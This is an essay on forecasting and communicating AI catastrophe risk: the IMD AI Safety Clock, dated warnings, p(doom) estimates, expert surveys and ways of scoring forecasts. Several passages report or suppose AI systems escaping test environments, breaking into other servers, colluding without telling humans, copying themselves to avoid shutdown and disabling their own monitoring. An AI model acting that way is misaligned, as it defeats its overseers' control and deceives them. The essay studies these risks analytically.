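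Still, in that example we can say that the hand would be two seconds further from midnight if AI had not advanced that year. Holz makes this kind of comparison himself when he argues that a world with climate change is more likely to end in nuclear war than a world without it. The board could publish such a comparison for each threat without claiming that the shares add up, and readers would then know whether AI had affected the setting.

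Holz would like more formality and has been working on what he calls a doomsday equation. He has found that the interactions between dangers matter most. Each danger taken alone gives a reasonable-sounding number, but even mild links between them change the total radically. He liked Shapira's suggestion that the board publish a table translating its settings into probabilities. His own estimate of the chance that civilisation ends from any cause, over something like a century, peaks at 30% or 40%. If the risk were the same every year, 40% over a century would be about half a percent a year, a figure few people would guess from hearing "85 seconds".

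### Clocks for AI alone

Shapira has a clock in his studio set at five minutes to midnight. He told Holz that he would have chosen 85 seconds, but that would have looked like midnight from a distance. Martyl chose her seven minutes for a similar visual reason.

IMD, a business school in Switzerland, made a more serious attempt in September 2024, when its researchers launched the AI Safety Clock. It tracks the risk from what they call uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities that acts without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and had reached 24 before September 2025, when IMD (2025) announced a four-minute jump to 20, the largest so far. In March 2026, IMD (2026) announced the latest move, to 18 minutes. All the announced changes have been towards midnight.

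On the page that explains its method, IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the school dismisses most predictions about general AI as subjective opinion and promises something more rigorous. Its researchers follow three things:

- sophistication, or how well AI reasons and solves problems;
- autonomy, or how far it works without human input;
- execution, or how much it can do in the physical world, for example through robots, infrastructure or weapons.

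They also follow regulation and the safety policies of AI companies. A dashboard collects material from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their judgement.

IMD's list of topics improves on the Doomsday Clock in one respect, because readers know in advance what kinds of event count and can complain if the researchers ignore one. But IMD has not published the kind of rubric that the Stanford students asked the Bulletin for. It gives no weights, no scores for the three dimensions and no rule for turning them into minutes, so outsiders cannot work out why the clock moved two minutes in March 2026 but four in September 2025.

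A thousand websites can supply more facts than a panel could read, but somebody still has to judge how much each fact should count, as the reasons given for the March move show. Those reasons include four major AI models released within 25 days, AI agents in the Windows taskbar, and the Pentagon's demand that the AI company Anthropic drop its safety restrictions for military use. These plausibly bear on whether people will keep control of AI. The same article also covers job cuts at the payments company Block and the higher risk of automation for women's jobs, which matter a great deal to the people affected but have little bearing on control. The European Union had also begun to enforce its AI law, which should have moved the hand back, but the article doesn't make clear by how much it did.

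The IMD researchers named developments that might cause the clock's next move, which the Bulletin's board rarely does. These included agents operating continuously across organisations with minimal oversight, and leading models beginning to coordinate with other AI systems. An incident that summer may have come close to what they described. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, describes a model under test at OpenAI that got out of its test environment and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents colluded, and none tried to tell a human. If IMD had specified beforehand how many minutes each development would move the clock, the incident would have tested it. Because IMD didn't, its researchers could move the hand or leave it alone and be equally consistent with what they wrote in March.

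Midnight on this clock marks the point at which uncontrolled AI *could* inflict significant harm, so it might pass without anyone being hurt, or even noticing. IMD compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery, but readers can easily project a date from its settings. The hand moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028.

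### Warnings with a date

Some people have said when they think AI could cause a catastrophe. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the odds at more than 10% within ten years, Tang reports. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported.

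A warning with a date can be checked once the date passes, unlike a Clock setting. If people are still in charge when Christiano's three years end in November 2029, how much that counts against him will depend on what he meant by "high." Suppose he meant 50%, and a sceptic says 5%. Three years without a takeover has a probability of 50% if he is right and 95% if the sceptic is, so it would favour the sceptic by about two to one, much as the long nuclear peace favours the lower estimate of nuclear risk. If Christiano meant 20%, the ratio falls to about 1.2 to one, which is very weak evidence. Survival would count even less against Hubinger's 10%, since that figure already implies we will probably survive. Coxon gives a date but says only "could," without a probability.

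So dates help most when the stated risk is large and the period is short. We can also learn from who changes their mind. Semafor describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so a warning from him is more informative than the same warning from someone who has always been alarmed.

A forecaster can get evidence sooner by predicting the steps along the way. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. In one ending, the developers slow down and keep control. In the other, AI kills almost everyone by about 2030.

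The group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on track and that progress on the measurable ones was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. Critics can fairly say that a countdown whose date keeps moving starts to resemble the Doomsday Clock. The difference is that the old dates remain on record, with reasons for the change, so readers can see the size of the error. The title did more harm than the revisions, because 2027 was earlier than the authors' median estimates even when the scenario came out.

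Accurate early predictions would not establish that the scenario's ending is right, though. The predictions for 2025 were mostly about what AI could do and how much companies would spend on it. The claim that very capable systems would turn on their makers is separate, and it could be false even if the world matched the scenario's curves for years.

Even a claim with a date, a number and a named opponent can be hard to judge. In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror," meaning an accident with the same effect, would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. Pinker later bet against him. COVID-19 began before the deadline and killed millions of people. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Pinker was right if it passed to people from animals without researchers' involvement. American intelligence agencies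 have disagreed about which happened, and the evidence that would settle it may no longer exist.

The two men had fixed the date and the number of victims, but the cause was the problem. An AI forecast could easily fail for the same reason. In the case of Holz's command post, people who had bet on an AI catastrophe could argue over whether a nuclear war counted because an AI system had given bad advice. Anyone who wants a usable forecast has to specify beforehand what part AI must play in the disaster and who will decide if the evidence is incomplete.

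### What warnings about AI do to the public

The most common complaint about such warnings is that they distract from AI's present harms, whether or not they are accurate. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI war machines while executives grow rich. This is partly a claim about psychology, which researchers can test.

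*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, a 2025 paper by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as bias, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

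That is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction uses it up. It doesn't rule out a more careful version. A survey respondent can be "very concerned" about more than one risk, but a legislature has limited days in session and a newspaper has limited reporters. If Lennard is right about distraction, it may be happening there, and a survey that shows people a few headlines would not detect it. The experiment also didn't test deadlines. Someone who hears "by 2030" may feel more urgency than someone who hears "one day," or may decide that it is too late to act.

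In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, published in Fortune, Forlini (2026) made the more practical objection that Coxon had not told anyone what to do about the danger. Research on fear appeals gives her objection some support, since frightening messages work better when they offer an effective action. The Bulletin does this better than most people who warn about AI, because its board ends each statement with steps governments could take and asks citizens to insist on them.

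On 12 September, days after Coxon's warning spread, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to keeping outside evaluators permanently on site, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon followed. The warning may not have been what prompted them, because pressure had been building before it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI improves itself.

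## Probabilities of AI catastrophe, 2022 to 2026

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is what people who follow AI safety call a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The term seems to have started as shorthand on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, where the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment in 2009. Few people outside such forums and AI laboratories knew it until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton began to warn the public about AI. That December, Kevin Roose introduced it to New York Times readers as Silicon Valley's grim new metric.

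By September 2026 politicians were reacting to such numbers. The day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that questions about p(doom) were rising. Two days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency." *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that more lawmakers wanted new rules for AI.

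Probabilities have a defined scale, unlike the Doomsday Clock's minutes to midnight, so an event with a 10% probability is a hundred times as likely as one with a 0.1% probability. To interpret a probability of AI catastrophe, a reader needs to know which event the speaker means, the date by which it must happen, and any conditions the speaker has assumed.

### Three figures, three questions

In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) recalls that in September 2025 Amodei saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% a year later. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, said 50%. These figures don't necessarily mean that Irving is five times as worried as Hubinger.

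The three men answered different questions, though. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years. Amodei gave no date and named no particular event, and things could go really badly while everybody stays alive, for example under a dictatorship that uses AI to hold power permanently. His estimate and Hubinger's might therefore be compatible. Irving's 50% applies only if somebody builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Someone who accepts his figure and sees a 30% chance that anyone builds such a system in the next decade would put the chance of both the system and the catastrophe at 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%.

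Journalists can also change what a figure means by leaving out its deadline or conditions. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept Hubinger's ten years in the headline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no deadline in its headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, described the figure as the chance without proper safeguards and added that Hubinger considers current risks low. Readers can't tell from the number whether his estimate includes that condition. If it does, his overall figure should be lower, because companies might adopt the safeguards.

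Christiano's 2023 estimates depended heavily on which event he was estimating. In a blog post called *My views on "doom"*, he estimated a probability of about 20% that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and about 46% that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in some way by then. Newspapers reported his p(doom) as 50%.

### Surveys and a tournament

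*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, the survey collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Each person who answered the extinction question saw one of three versions.

A year earlier, from June to October 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues had run a more elaborate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions regardless of subject.

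Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. The organisers paid for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody could be paid after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting other participants' answers.

The main medians from the two projects are:

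| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
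| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |

The first two rows can't both be right. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so no individual made this mistake, but mentioning loss of control apparently brought a vivid story to mind and raised the estimates. The doubling exaggerates the effect, since most people answer in round numbers and a small shift can push a median from 5% to 10%. The averages differed less, at about 16% and 19%.

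Wording affected the survey's dates even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2047, but they put the 50% date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation at 2116, although the two events sound nearly the same. A survey is more useful for measuring change, provided the question stays the same. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given to the same question a year before. The Bulletin's board has never had a way to measure such shifts.

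In the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', and the gap hardly narrowed even though participants were paid to argue for months. Each group had reason to doubt the other. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, when predicting little change is usually a good strategy.

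### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the organisers could score by 2025. Four of these were about AI progress, which both the experts and the superforecasters had badly underestimated. Three were about how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

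The four questions were far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models decided them all. Multiplying the experts' advantages on each question, which gives about 65 to one, therefore overstates the evidence for their view. Its true weight is probably nearer to that of the Olympiad question alone, which favours the experts by less than four to one. This evidence is also about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the disagreement about extinction.

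Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, though both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

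The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so a good score on the first 38 questions is little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%. It planned to question a panel of experts about AI progress repeatedly, which would help with another problem, that people still use the figures from 2022.

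### Where the Lancet study got "low"

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 threats to human health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission gave two of them "extinction potential" before 2100: the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) led with the judgment that the likelihood of both "remains low."

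The commission modelled good and bad futures for familiar threats such as obesity and measured the difference in years of healthy life, but it had no history of extinctions to model. Anderson traced its estimates for AI to the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%. So a finding that made news in October 2026 depended on forecasts that participants had stopped updating in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

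The experts' 3% might still be about right despite its age. But the forecasters who gave the lower figure had also given AI a 2.3% chance of achieving what it did at the Olympiad in 2025. The tournament's question also covered more than malicious use, so the commission used an estimate for a broader event than the one it named.

Dockrill writes that the commission left out mirror life because nobody has made it yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. Nobody has made an AI that can kill everyone either. The difference is that a group of forecasters had already put a number on the danger from AI, which does not mean the evidence for it is better.

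### Whether policy makers should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the strongest case against these figures in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count outcomes in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers, but human extinction by AI has no reference class. The second is to calculate from a theory, as an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a feeling expressed as a number. Like Pinker, they think such a number shows only how confident the speaker is.

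Forecasters can reply that judgement has a good record on other one-off events, such as elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a record tells us little about very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of some disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, her error adds on average only 0.009², or 0.000081, to her penalty. An error of ten percentage points on an ordinary question adds over a hundred times as much. She could therefore be one of the best forecasters in the world and still overstate the chance of every rare disaster tenfold. She could equally understate it, so this argument doesn't favour the low figures.

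The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had defended subjective probabilities four months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that a number is a clearer way of saying what people already say with words like "unlikely," which one listener may take as 30% and another as 1%. He also argued that giving a probability doesn't imply knowing much about the subject. People should give heads a 50% chance when a coin is fair, and also when they know it is biased but don't know which way. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that policy debates are harder when nobody has a set of estimates to disagree with.

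A New York City Council hearing in October 2026 supports Alexander on this. Former insiders testified that it is "more likely than not" that humanity loses control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big the risk is (Gioino 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). A council member can ask the insiders what they mean by losing control and what would change their minds, but she has much less to question in the companies' answer.

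Alexander's argument shows that numbers are good for stating beliefs, but Narayanan and Kapoor were asking whether a government may restrict people's freedom because of them. Their objection is strongest when the decision depends on which number is right. Some decisions don't, such as whether to include AI in the Lancet commission's list of threats. The commission required each threat to take away at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100. If extinction took 40 healthy years from each of eight billion people, the total loss would be 320 billion years. The expected loss would be about 1.3 billion years at the superforecasters' 0.4% and 9.6 billion at the experts' 3%, so AI belongs on the list either way. But an eightfold disagreement could easily decide the much harder question of whether to halt AI development altogether.

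Pinker's complaint that the Clock has no published method applies to some of these figures more than others. Grace and Karger published their questions and how they combined the answers, so an outsider can find the flaw in the loss-of-control question. A single p(doom) given in an interview usually comes with no more explanation of how it was reached than a Clock setting does.

### Ten safe years

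Goldberg argued that no outcome could prove the Doomsday Clock's setters wrong. Probabilities are easier to test in principle, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence against the higher estimates, but for the estimates in this debate that evidence is very weak.

Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 75 years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both spread it evenly. The chance of getting through the first decade safely is then 0.9^(10/75), or 98.6%, under the first estimate and 0.999^(10/75), or 99.99%, under the second. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should, after ten safe years, give the second a probability of 50.3%. The decades without nuclear war were much better evidence about estimates of nuclear risk, because the period has been far longer and the estimates compared were much higher per year.

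Spreading the risk evenly across years simplifies the arithmetic but is doubtful for AI. Today's risk depends on what today's systems can do, and a system too weak to escape human control poses almost no danger of takeover however many years it runs. The risk should therefore rise as AI becomes more capable and may peak soon after somebody builds superintelligence. It could then fall if people learn to control such systems.

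Survival is somewhat more informative if the predicted risk comes earlier. If the first person assigns the whole 10% to the next ten years, she expects to survive them with probability 90%, and a safe decade favours the sceptic by 1.11 to one. That is the most that ten years of survival can count against a 10% forecast. Her forecast includes no risk after that decade, so she would then have to say either that the danger had passed or that she had got the date wrong.

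Counting years is probably the wrong way to test these estimates, because ten years without a catastrophe before anyone builds superintelligence are very little evidence about what it would do. If somebody builds it and people are still safely in charge long afterwards, a sceptic who put the risk at 1% will have given that outcome about twice the probability that Irving did at 50%.

### Scoring the steps on the way

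The two people can test their views before any catastrophe if those views also lead them to disagree about nearer events. They could ask, for example, whether by the end of 2028 an AI system will copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running for a month after the developer tries to stop it. Suppose the worried forecaster says 40% and the sceptic 5%. Either outcome would be far stronger evidence than ten years without a catastrophe, favouring her by eight to one if it happens and him by about 1.6 to one if it doesn't.

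This works only with resolution criteria, rules that both sides fix in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. To cover a case like the model that got out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026, the two sides would have to agree on whether an escape during a safety test counts, how to establish that the developer had really tried to stop the system, and who would decide the outcome if the company kept its logs private. Rees and Pinker had not fixed similar rules for deciding the cause of a pandemic.

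Similar questions could cover capabilities, such as whether AI can run a research project without human help, or failed safeguards, such as whether a company reports that a model disabled its own monitoring. The tournament already has some that resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. This makes it clear who decides the outcome, though relying on one person seems crude. The predictions in *AI 2027* can also be scored early.

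Even people who agree about all the steps can disagree about how likely the catastrophe is. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks to look for questions whose answers would resolve this disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. One of the best short-term questions was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

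The groups' forecasts were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a collapse in population or human wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon things could go wrong, and the sceptics thought people would have far longer to prevent harm.
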